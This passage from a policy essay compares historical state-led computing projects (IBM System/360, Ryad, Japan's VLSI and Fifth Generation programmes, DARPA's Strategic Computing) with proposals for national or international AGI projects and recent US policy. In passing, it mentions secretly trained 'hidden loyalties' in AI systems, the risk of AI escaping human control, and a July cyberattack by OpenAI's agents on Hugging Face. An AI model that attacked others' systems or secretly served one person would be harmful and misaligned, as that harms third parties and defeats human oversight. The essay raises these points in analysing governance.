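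AIwire (2014) gives the project's original budget as $675 million. The final cost was about $5 billion, more than seven times that budget and twice IBM's revenue in 1962. The worst part was the operating system, OS/360, which Frederick Brooks managed. Orange Pill Wiki's *OS/360* describes it as late and over budget despite its hundreds of programmers. Brooks drew on the experience in *The Mythical Man-Month*, which argues that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

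These faults resemble those of Ryad, so private ownership did not make a large computing project run smoothly. But unlike Ryad's builders, IBM risked losing its customers if the machines were not good enough. In O'Reilly's *Case Study*, an extract from a later book, Brooks says that the project's boldest decision was to stop developing IBM's six existing product lines. Customers who did not want to rewrite their programs for System/360 could buy competitors' machines that were compatible with their existing IBM computers. IBM was also spending its own money and could not expect a ministry to cover the loss.

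By the autumn of 1966 IBM had sold 4,000 of the new computers and had orders for another 20,000. Its managers could see from those orders that customers wanted the machines despite problems with the software. Soviet planners never had an equivalent measure, because they counted a faulty ES-1050 as a delivery just as they counted a working computer.

System/360 and Ryad imposed much the same architecture, so comparing them also helps to separate the effect of a single architecture from other causes. Since a single architecture worked well for IBM and its customers, Ryad's problems must have come mainly from other factors, such as weak component factories and the lack of any alternative for dissatisfied customers.

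### New kinds of computer from outside IBM

IBM was less willing to develop ideas that threatened its own sales. John Cocke, an IBM engineer, designed an early reduced instruction set (RISC) processor, which used simpler instructions that it could carry out faster. Ted Codd, an IBM researcher, developed the theory of relational databases. IBM was slow to sell products based on either idea, because its managers feared that these would compete with existing products.

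In both cases the federal government paid university researchers to continue the work, and new companies sold the results. DARPA supported RISC designs at Berkeley and Stanford. Sun Microsystems, founded in 1982, used the Berkeley design in its workstations, powerful desktop computers for engineers. Universities with DARPA money accounted for 80% of Sun's sales in its first year. Public money supported the product until it found private buyers, as had happened with the first integrated circuits.

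The minicomputer also came largely from outside IBM. Kenneth Olsen, who had worked on Whirlwind, founded Digital Equipment Corporation and said it was based entirely on Whirlwind technology. Its machines were cheap enough for a single laboratory or department to buy.

The personal computer owed less to the government. Douglas Engelbart, whose research ARPA and NASA funded, demonstrated the mouse and on-screen windows in 1968. Xerox built on these ideas in its 1973 Alto computer but never sold it successfully. Steve Jobs saw the Alto in 1979 and used many of its features in Apple's Lisa and Macintosh. Hobbyists had meanwhile shown that people would buy small machines built around cheap microprocessors, and IBM did not release its own personal computer until 1981.

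IBM still accounted for about half of the research and development spending in the American computer industry in 1984. One company therefore had a large share of the industry's money and engineers, but it couldn't keep others out of the market. According to Alic, the government's antitrust action also encouraged independent software companies from the late 1960s.

American computing thus combined large concentrated projects with open competition. It was most decentralised in its sources of funding and customers, so people whose ideas had been rejected could try elsewhere. The evidence supports having several funders and room for new companies more than it supports leaving everything to the market.

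### Japan's VLSI project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) directed several computing programmes in a market economy. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Launch of the large ultra-high-performance computer development project* (2023) describes a 1966 programme to spend 10 billion yen on a computer that would outperform IBM's System/360 by 1971. IBM announced System/360's successor, System/370, in 1970, so MITI's target was out of date before the deadline.

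A more famous programme began after news of IBM's Future System plan reached Japan in 1974. Okuyama, the head of a Japanese chip company, recalls that IBM was expected to have million-bit memory chips by 1980. Japanese companies had only just finished developing 4,000-bit chips. Reaching a million bits would take four more generations, and at three years per generation they would not get there until 1988.

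From 1976 to 1980 MITI brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba to work on very large-scale integration (VLSI), putting very many components on one chip. METI, the ministry's successor, puts the total cost at about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan gives 110 billion on one page but about 70 billion on another.

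Researchers from the five companies and a government institute worked in one joint laboratory. They studied basic manufacturing techniques, such as how to make finer patterns on silicon, and avoided subjects on which the companies were competing. Each company then used the results to develop its own chips. MITI therefore centralised one stage of the work, while the rest stayed competitive. Japan had also opened its market to imported integrated circuits in 1974, under American pressure, so Japanese buyers could turn to foreign suppliers.

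METI says the laboratory developed the most advanced technology of the time for making fine patterns on chips. According to *VLSI in Japan*, an article from the early 1980s, Japan already led the world in developing VLSI. Japanese companies went on to dominate the memory chip market that decade, and American companies complained that the Japanese government was unfairly targeting their industry.

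It is uncertain how much of this success was due to the project. Japan's national telephone company had its own chip programme, and the manufacturers invested heavily. The National Academies record that Japanese chip companies did almost no joint research in the 1980s, which were their best years. The project may have given them a common base for that decade, but competition between them probably explains much of the rest of their success.

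The United States later tried something similar. In 1987 fourteen American chip companies set up a consortium called SEMATECH, and from 1988 the government matched their contributions with $100 million a year. SEMATECH first planned to develop manufacturing processes itself, but soon decided to help the companies that made chip-making equipment. The American share of the equipment market, which had fallen from 75% to 40% during the 1980s, was back up to 53% by 1992. American chip makers were also doing well in microprocessors by then, so the recovery was not due to the consortium alone.

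### The Fifth Generation project

In 1982 MITI began a ten-year project to develop a new type of computer for artificial intelligence. Programmers would give the machine facts and rules, and it would work out the consequences, an approach called logic programming. From "every parent is older than their child" and "Ann is Ben's parent", for example, it could conclude that Ann is older than Ben. Many processors would share the work to make this fast enough for large problems.

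*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993) reports that the project cost 54.15 billion yen ($417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers at a new central institute, ICOT.

Engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation project built parallel machines and wrote software for them, including a database system, a theorem prover and a program for legal reasoning. Few people outside the project wanted the machines, because ordinary workstations and microprocessors had become so fast that specialised computers were not worth using. In June 1992 the New York Times called the project "Japan's Lost Generation".

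The project's defenders point out that it largely met its own technical aims, even if it had no commercial success. Watkins, summarising the New York Times article, adds that the project trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the plan was the most valuable part, because making it brought together Japan's leading experts and spread information to industry. He also credited the project with changing how European governments organised research, since companies and universities there had previously had little contact.

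Some of these defenders were close to the project, including Tick (1992), who discloses in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that he had worked at ICOT on a research grant and had an insider's view. The claim about training is plausible, but universities might have trained the same people for less. The technical defence is stronger, because it shows that the engineers were competent and that the choice of goal was the problem. MITI had treated a computer for logical inference as the next step after ordinary computers, but it turned out to be a specialised product.

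### The Strategic Computing Initiative

American officials saw the Fifth Generation project as a threat. In 1983 DARPA proposed spending $600 million on its own machine intelligence programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, and it spent about $1 billion over the next ten years. The programme covered chips, faster computers and AI software, which DARPA planned to combine in three military demonstrations: a robotic vehicle that could cross rough country, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to advise naval commanders.

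DARPA signed contracts with many companies and universities rather than working through a central institute like ICOT, and nearly half of the money went directly to industry. But its managers tried to schedule breakthroughs so that new chips would be ready for new computers, which would run the software that the demonstrations needed. If each of these four stages had a 70% chance of being ready on time, independently of the others, there would be only a 24% chance that all four were.

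*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) counts at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the Strategic Computing programme. The programme's goals also kept changing, and by the early 1990s a wider federal programme for supercomputers and networks had absorbed it. Thinking Machines, which built the programme's best-known parallel computer, sold 90% of its machines to federal agencies or defence contractors before it went bankrupt.

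DARPA had commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but withdrew its funding before they finished, and they never got full access to its records. They found that even veterans of the programme disagreed about its goals and achievements. Later writers disagree as well:

- War on the Rocks refers to the programme's "eventual collapse".
- Alic thinks it would be misleading to call it a failure, because its goals were so varied and military technology can take twenty years to reach the field.
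- Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, suggests that many of the goals were impossible at the time, however well DARPA had managed the work.
- Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no money, and wonders what would have happened if DARPA had backed networking research instead.

Bowen's comparison benefits from hindsight, since nobody in 1983 could have known to choose the web over AI. A fairer comparison is with DARPA's own chip design programme, which began in 1978. Its managers let researchers propose most of the projects and publish the results. The programme also paid for MOSIS, a service that combined many researchers' designs into one production run and returned finished chips within four to ten weeks. By 1989 people at more than 360 institutions had used MOSIS. The programme also supported the RISC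 processors and the work that led to Sun Microsystems.

The same agency therefore did much better, at least commercially, when it gave many groups a cheap way to test their ideas than when it tried to coordinate a whole field towards three demonstrations. But chip design was easier, because engineers already knew how to make chips and could quickly tell whether a new one worked.

### Known targets and uncertain routes

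| | VLSI project | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1976–1980 | 1982–1992 | 1983–1993 |
| Cost | About 73 billion yen | 54 billion yen ($417 million) | About $1 billion |
| Goal | Techniques for making denser chips | A parallel computer for logical inference | Machine intelligence for military use |
| Organisation | Joint laboratory of five competing companies | Central institute | DARPA contracts with companies and universities |
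| Main result | Advanced manufacturing techniques, which the companies used | Working machines with few buyers | Some useful technology, but no general machine intelligence |

The VLSI project had a well-understood target. The Japanese companies could not simply copy a million-bit chip, because IBM had abandoned its Future System plan in 1975 and nobody had yet made such a chip. But they knew they needed finer patterns and fewer defects, and they could measure both. They also knew that computer makers would buy better memory chips, partly because several of the companies made computers themselves. The companies paid about 60% of the project's cost, which they would have been less likely to do for a product they did not expect to use.

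The Fifth Generation's engineers could also measure their progress by counting the logical steps a machine performed per second, but they could not learn from this whether logical inference was a good route to machine intelligence. Much human knowledge is hard to write down as rules, and Strategic Computing had the same difficulty with its expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by applying many rules. AI developers later made much faster progress with neural networks, which learn from examples. Neural networks also run on many processors at once, so MITI and DARPA were right about parallel computing but had mostly paired it with the wrong software.

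Specialised hardware had a further disadvantage, because ordinary chips kept improving while engineers designed it. Suppose a special machine is designed to be ten times as fast as the ordinary computers of the day, but takes five years to build. If ordinary computers double in speed every eighteen months, they will be about as fast as the special machine by the time it is finished.

Money may also explain part of the difference. The VLSI project spent about 18 billion yen a year, more than three times the Fifth Generation's average. But with a larger budget, the Fifth Generation would have produced more inference machines, for which there was little demand.

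A wrong choice by MITI or DARPA also did less harm than one by the Soviet planners, because the government lost money but did not commit the rest of its industry to that choice. Japanese companies sent engineers to ICOT but kept making ordinary computers, so customers who did not want inference machines had plenty of others to buy.

A known target does not guarantee catching up, because the Soviet planners had one too. IBM's System/360 was already on sale when they decided to copy it, whereas the Japanese companies were trying to match chips that did not yet exist. The Ryad programme kept the Soviet lag about constant, while Japan took the lead in memory chips within a few years of the VLSI project. Both governments directed the effort to catch up, so central direction alone cannot explain the difference. The Japanese manufacturers had customers who could refuse to buy from them, but they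 also started with much better factories and could buy Western equipment that export controls kept from the Soviet Union.

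## Proposals for a single national AGI project

Japan's VLSI project put engineers from five companies in one laboratory but left the companies to compete over everything else. Proposals for a national AGI project range from arrangements looser than this to full state ownership, and their supporters often don't make clear which they want.

### Contracting, directing, merging and nationalising

A government could take part in AGI development in four ways:

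- Contracting: it pays companies for specified work, and they keep their own managers and other customers. NASA bought Apollo's rockets and spacecraft this way.
- Directing: the companies stay private, but officials can tell them what to work on first, what to share or when to stop.
- Merging: one management takes over the staff, chips and research of several companies. The owners could be private investors, the state or both.
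- Nationalising: the state takes ownership.

None of these requires the others. The Soviet state owned every rocket design bureau, but Korolev and Chelomei worked on separate flights to the Moon. If a government bought OpenAI and Anthropic and left their managements alone, it would own both companies but would not have a concentrated project. Groves ran a concentrated project even though the government did not own DuPont, one of his main contractors.

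### The proposals of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that the US government would take charge of AGI development by about 2027 or 2028, because a start-up could not protect superintelligence from foreign spies and should not control it. He expected the leading researchers to move to a secure site, but he did not think the government would have to buy their companies. He imagined a joint venture between the AI developers, the cloud companies and the government, perhaps under defence contracts, which the companies would join more or less voluntarily.

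That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, made a Manhattan-style programme its top recommendation to Congress (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). The specific measures it listed were more modest and amounted to contracting. Congress would let the government sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department would give the goods they needed its highest priority rating. The commission did not ask for a merger or name anyone to run the programme.

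### American policy up to December 2026

President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project in his November 2025 executive order on the Genesis Mission. He directed the Department of Energy to link its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and to use AI to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. Private AI companies are partners in the mission but still develop their own frontier models separately.

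On 29 September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking others in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* describes its commitments as voluntary.

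Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force, under the director of national intelligence, will coordinate federal policy and report to Trump and his chief of staff. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not be a research laboratory.

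The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to report to Trump. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the report's subjects, including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The charter reportedly also proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches. At their first meeting, the members commissioned a risk study from the president's science advisers and agreed to develop a system for companies to report incidents. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

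*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders warned companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They have not announced any powers of their own to enforce this. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton told CNBC the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that nobody knew what authority Clayton would have, or whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models.

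None of these measures is a single national AGI project. The federal government does not control the frontier developers' money, staff or methods, and the developers still compete. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement by 2 December.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that oligarchs should not control it. He objects to Anthropic's proposal that regulators block models that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which he reads as permission to harm up to 50. That reading is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms lawful. But his broader complaint, that a company should not propose the limits on its own product, does not depend on it.

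Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He points out that people call for political control of every major new technology, always for much the same reasons, such as safety, security and jobs. This pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it can't show that all of them are wrong, and the United States did put the atomic bomb under state control.

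### How much computing power a national project could buy

In a July 2025 article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Berg and Ho estimated what an American project could achieve with the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or NASA at its peak. Annual spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025. NASA's spending, which included work besides Apollo, peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

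They measure the result in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations used to train a model. Their calculation for the larger budget goes as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Spend $244 billion a year for three years | $732 billion |
| Leave out the 20% that goes on things other than hardware | $586 billion |
| Allow for chips that do 30% more per dollar each year | Equivalent to $779 billion at the first year's prices |
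| Multiply by 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² operations a second |
| Run all the chips for 100 days | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Assume 40% of full speed, then double it for less precise arithmetic | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

They also projected Nvidia's sales to estimate how many AI chips the United States would have by the end of 2027. This gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s (a common Nvidia chip of the time) and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lies between this and their first result. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so applying the assumptions in the last two rows of the table to 27 million of them gives 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to the headline figure.

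A run of that size would be about 500 times as large as the one for Grok 3, the largest model when Berg and Ho wrote, and 10,000 times as large as the one for GPT-4. Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 500-fold increase takes four and a half years, so a developer following the trend from Grok 3's release in early 2025 would reach that size in the second half of 2029. Berg and Ho therefore put the national project about two years ahead of the trend.

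The result depends little on the budget. With $122 billion a year, the project could buy half as much computing power, a difference equal to six months of growth at the trend rate.

They argue that electricity would not be the main obstacle. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first, to concentrate electrical power in one place. Groves had a similar priority for materials during the Manhattan Project.

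### What the estimate leaves out

Berg and Ho assume that the project has ample money and political support, and that Nvidia can deliver the chips. They acknowledge that a war over Taiwan, which might be the reason for starting such a project, could also cut off the supply of chips. Large purchases might also raise chip prices.

Time could be a harder limit than money. Before a very large training run, engineers train a series of smaller models to find faults that appear only as models grow. Berg and Ho think this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected. Groves saved time by skipping pilot plants and then repairing the full-sized factories, but a fault that ruined a 100-day run on every available chip would waste all 100 days.

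The assumption that a project could use every available chip is also very strong. Companies use many of their chips to serve customers and run experiments. A project that devoted the whole national stock to one model would have to interrupt that work for more than three months or find other chips for it.

The estimate is also about computing power, and more computing power does not guarantee AGI. A project could complete the training run on schedule and find that the model still lacked an important ability.

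### Merging when private spending is already larger

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. That is three times Berg and Ho's larger budget and about 2.4% of the GDP figure Berg and Ho used, compared with NASA's 0.8%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the companies' total includes data centres abroad and equipment for ordinary cloud customers. Even so, the need for Apollo-scale funding is no longer a good reason for a government project.

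A merger would mainly put existing chips under one management. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling American chips would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power, equal to about a year of growth at the trend rate. The gain would be smaller if a few companies already held most of the chips. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier. If they had equal computing power, a merger would give the combined project twice as much as either has now, equal to only six months of growth.

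How long the benefit lasted would depend on how the merger affected later progress. If the merged project lost three months of its lead to rivals each year, as in the earlier example, a one-year head start would last four years.

A merger could also reduce funding. Investors pay for data centres because they expect to sell what the data centres produce. If a government project stopped selling its best models, taxpayers would have to replace some of that investment. If they had to pay $725 billion a year, that would be about three times the share of the economy that NASA received at its peak. A project that kept selling its best models would avoid much of this cost but have less computing power left for training.

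A government could still offer things that private money can't easily buy, such as faster permits for power stations, protection by intelligence agencies and legal authority to make companies share research. It could provide most of these to several companies without merging them.

### Racing, speed, security and power

In a research note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively oppose a merger. They consider how one would change racing, security and the distribution of power, and discuss speed as part of the race with China.

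With one Western project, companies would no longer have to rush a model out before a competitor did. Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could race one another and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also make developers safer, for instance by leading them to examine one another's systems for faults. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this kind of competition a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Those companies then became more interested in those practices.

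The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, which encourages others to race too. He also considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". The case for a merger has become stronger since Hadshar and Davidson's note came out in 2024, because they relied partly on regulation to restrain separate companies and the United States still has no such law. They had listed this possibility as one way they could be wrong.

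Hadshar and Davidson argue that a faster American project could mean less racing with China, since a country with a longer lead has more room to slow down later. But a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically hard to stop and use that lead. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. A supporter of a merger could answer that China may not have enough advanced chips to keep up, whatever it does, and Hadshar and Davidson accept that this would strengthen the case for merging.

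A single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more money and government help to do it. But it would also be a more valuable target, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect a merger to do more against ordinary thieves than against China, which is skilled enough to steal from a single project and would have an even stronger motive to try. Aschenbrenner thought that only a government could keep out a determined state. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason why the government couldn't protect several companies, though they say they are not experts on security. The Manhattan Project gives both sides reason to doubt government protection, since the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs worked inside its most secret laboratory.

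The concentration of power is the deciding issue for them. If the project had no Western competitors, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice misconduct. One example is a hidden loyalty, where someone trains an AI system to secretly serve a particular person. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so the public would have weaker AI than the project's owners. And it would work more closely with the president, who can supervise one project more easily than five. They fear a small group could use these advantages to seize permanent control.

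Aschenbrenner answered that private executives with superintelligence would be even less accountable, whereas the American government has courts, elections and a long-established chain of command. Ackerman makes a similar objection to oligarchs. This is a good argument against leaving the companies alone, but it does not show that one project is safer than several under government supervision. Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that checks on a single project would last. A company has to sell good products to survive, while a government project would sell them only as long as its policy required it.

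One proposed compromise is for a central project to do only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests. It would then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. MITI's VLSI laboratory divided work with companies similarly, but those companies could have developed chips without the laboratory, whereas the AI companies would depend on the central project for every new model.

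Their conclusion also depends on how likely they think AI systems are to escape human control and take over. They put the risk at under 10%, lower than many other researchers do. Someone who thought the risk was much higher, and expected a single project to reduce it, could reasonably accept more concentrated power.

### How rivals might respond to a national project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a Manhattan Project for AI wrongly assumes other countries would tolerate it. A rival that expected the United States to gain permanent dominance, or to lose control of a dangerous system, would have strong reasons to interfere before either happened. It could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy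 with nuclear deterrence.

Berg and Ho's plan would be especially exposed, because a single site that used more power than New York City would be impossible to hide. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, was secret, and German bombers could not reach its factories.

The threat would be less convincing if the rival could not tell when a project was close to superintelligence, or if it feared American retaliation. The Soviet Union spied on the American bomb project and built its own bomb, but did not attack the project. An AI project might provoke a stronger reaction if its rivals believed they would have no time to catch up.

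This argument also applies to private companies, since a government that feared superintelligence could sabotage a company's data centre. A national project would be a more obvious target, and its hostile purpose would be harder to deny. Even a proposal to slow down can look hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony".

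### Going faster or going slower

Most of these proposals treat a single project as a way to reach AGI sooner, but by the autumn of 2026 the heads of the leading companies were asking for more time. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His reasons included AI's growing role in developing its successors and the July cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

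*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, describes the co-founder's plan. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek wider agreements. He thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, provided that China did not overtake the United States and its allies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development.

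Berg and Ho's national project would reach a given amount of computing power about two years early. If a government used the project to move faster, it would lose about as much time as Amodei hopes to gain.

In November Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government authority to block training or releases. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If a company needed six months for each generation and could not overlap the wait with other work, each generation would take eight to nine months, slowing progress by a quarter to a third.

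None of this requires a merger. Ya Libnan quotes Amodei as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Companies have slowed down a little without a law, but any company that does so risks losing ground to the others. Anthropic, for example, delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, objects that such rules impose fixed costs that large companies can afford and small ones can't. He calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that protects the companies it is supposed to restrain.

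A single national project could slow down more easily than separate companies could, because one manager could order a pause without asking competitors to agree or checking that they complied. Amodei mentions that some agreements between competing companies would be legally difficult without government support, and a single project would not need them. But the same manager could also order everyone to go faster. Clayton, who now leads federal AI policy, has told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and Trump has rejected the companies' call to slow down. People who want a single project in order to gain time would therefore need a law requiring it to stop under stated conditions, passed before the merger, while there were still separate companies to fall back on.

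## Proposals for an international AGI project

A national AGI project would answer to one government. In an international project, several governments would have to agree on who gives the orders, and they would not fully trust one another.

The countries in an international AGI project would have to decide how to divide the votes. If every country had one vote, the others could overrule the country that supplied most of the money and chips. If votes were proportional to funding, the largest contributor might be able to ignore everyone else.

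The members of an international project would also have to decide which parts of their work to show one another. If each of nine members independently had a 5% chance each year of letting a spy take something vital, the chance of at least one such theft in a given year would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. But if members hid their work from one another, it would be harder to check whether the project was safe.

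Governments usually want their own companies to receive work in proportion to their contributions, even if another country's companies could do it better.

Members might also leave. Suppose a country is entitled to 52% of the profits and cares only about money. It gains by leaving once it thinks its chance of keeping all the profits for itself is above 52%. This chance probably rises as the project nears success.

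### A CERN-like laboratory and MAGIC

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a common model for a joint project. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a "CERN for AGI" as a project that governments would run jointly, either among Western allies or worldwide. He thinks it might be fairer than an American project and more acceptable to other great powers. But he doubts that it could match the pace of private companies or keep secrets with staff from all over the world. CERN does not have the secrecy problem, because fundamental physics does not need to be protected from theft.

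A joint laboratory would not stop companies and governments from running their own projects. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, therefore propose making all other advanced AI development illegal. Member states would require cloud companies to block training runs outside the consortium above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4's training run at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit was a twentieth of the compute used to train a model already on sale.

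MAGIC's researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe before building anything more capable. Their first products would be systems for particular scientific problems, and all member states would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues do not set out voting rules or discuss whether governments would accept the ban.

They acknowledge that concentrating safety research in one place could slow it down, and suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories might work better. They also see a conflict between including many countries and keeping secrets, so they propose letting many countries join the ban but few take part in the most sensitive research. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets, but it is a poor example because Soviet spies worked inside it.

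Belfield proposes a more gradual start. The United States, its allies and private companies would run a pilot project, put in more money if it went well and later take over the remaining frontier projects. This would let the partners find out whether they could work together before they depended on one another.

### How Intelsat began

Intelsat, which built the first worldwide satellite communications network, is a closer precedent than CERN in one respect, because its product was commercial. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history and recommend it as a model in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

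President Kennedy announced the network in May 1961, in the same speech as the Moon landing. His government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. AT&T, which carried nearly all international telephone calls from the United States, was planning its own network, mainly for rich countries. Its satellites would move across the sky, so tracking them would require expensive ground stations. The government preferred satellites that keep pace with the Earth's rotation, which could serve poorer countries through simpler stations.

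In August 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with some public control. Telephone and telegraph companies held half of its shares and the public held the other half. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. Comsat raised $200 million from investors in 1964.

The American government kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations. It expected them to want one vote per country, and feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc, so the Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, but lacked the technology.

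The countries signed interim agreements in August 1964. Members invested in the satellite system and paid to use it. In return, they received a share of the income, service and free access to the technical information. Comsat managed the network and hired other companies to build it.

Votes depended on expected use, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1% at first and never less than 50.5%, but these figures are slightly inconsistent. New members could receive up to 17% of the votes, which would have shrunk the founders' shares in proportion and reduced 60.1% to 49.9%. A starting share of 61% would have fallen to 50.6%.

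The United States could therefore block anything, but it could not take the most important decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed 12.5% of the votes in addition to the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could then delay the United States on those matters, but could not stop it if Canada, Japan and Australia all voted with it.

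Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. It achieved worldwide coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

### Renegotiation, competition and privatisation

The United States had promised to negotiate permanent agreements later so that it could get the interim ones quickly. Those talks began in February 1969, and the new agreements took effect four years later. They capped the American vote at 40% and gave Intelsat control of its own management, though Comsat stayed on as manager until 1979. The agreements set out a procedure for members who wanted separate satellite systems.

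Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, and its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small. But Canada launched a domestic communications satellite in 1972, Europe had its own regional system by 1983, and President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984. The first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic followed in 1988.

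Competition forced Intelsat to lower its prices in rich countries. Its rules against price discrimination meant it also had to lower them in poor countries, where it had few competitors. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to support a network for winning friends abroad. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### Did American control make Intelsat work?

MacAskill's plan for AGI would give countries other than the United States a say in only a few major decisions. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), letting the United States "call the shots day to day" would make the project more feasible and less bureaucratic.

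Intelsat's history partly supports this. Governments took more than two years to negotiate the permanent agreements and almost two more to bring them into force, but Comsat could keep running the network in the meantime. A committee of governments that had to approve every contract might have found it much harder to do so.

But the Americans also had most of the technology and all of the rockets that Intelsat could use. Comsat had ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, before the other countries signed anything, so it is weak evidence about how well the members worked together. Members took most decisions unanimously, although the smaller ones may have agreed because they knew they would lose a vote. A better test would compare Intelsat's performance before and after Comsat stopped managing it, but MacAskill and Hadshar do not examine the later period in detail.

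Intelsat was also probably not the fastest option. MacAskill and Hadshar think AT&T could have connected some countries sooner, because engineers understood its kind of satellite better. The American government chose a joint project for political reasons and accepted some delay. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a joint project under strong leadership can work, but not that it will be faster than a private company.

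### ITER and parts from seven members

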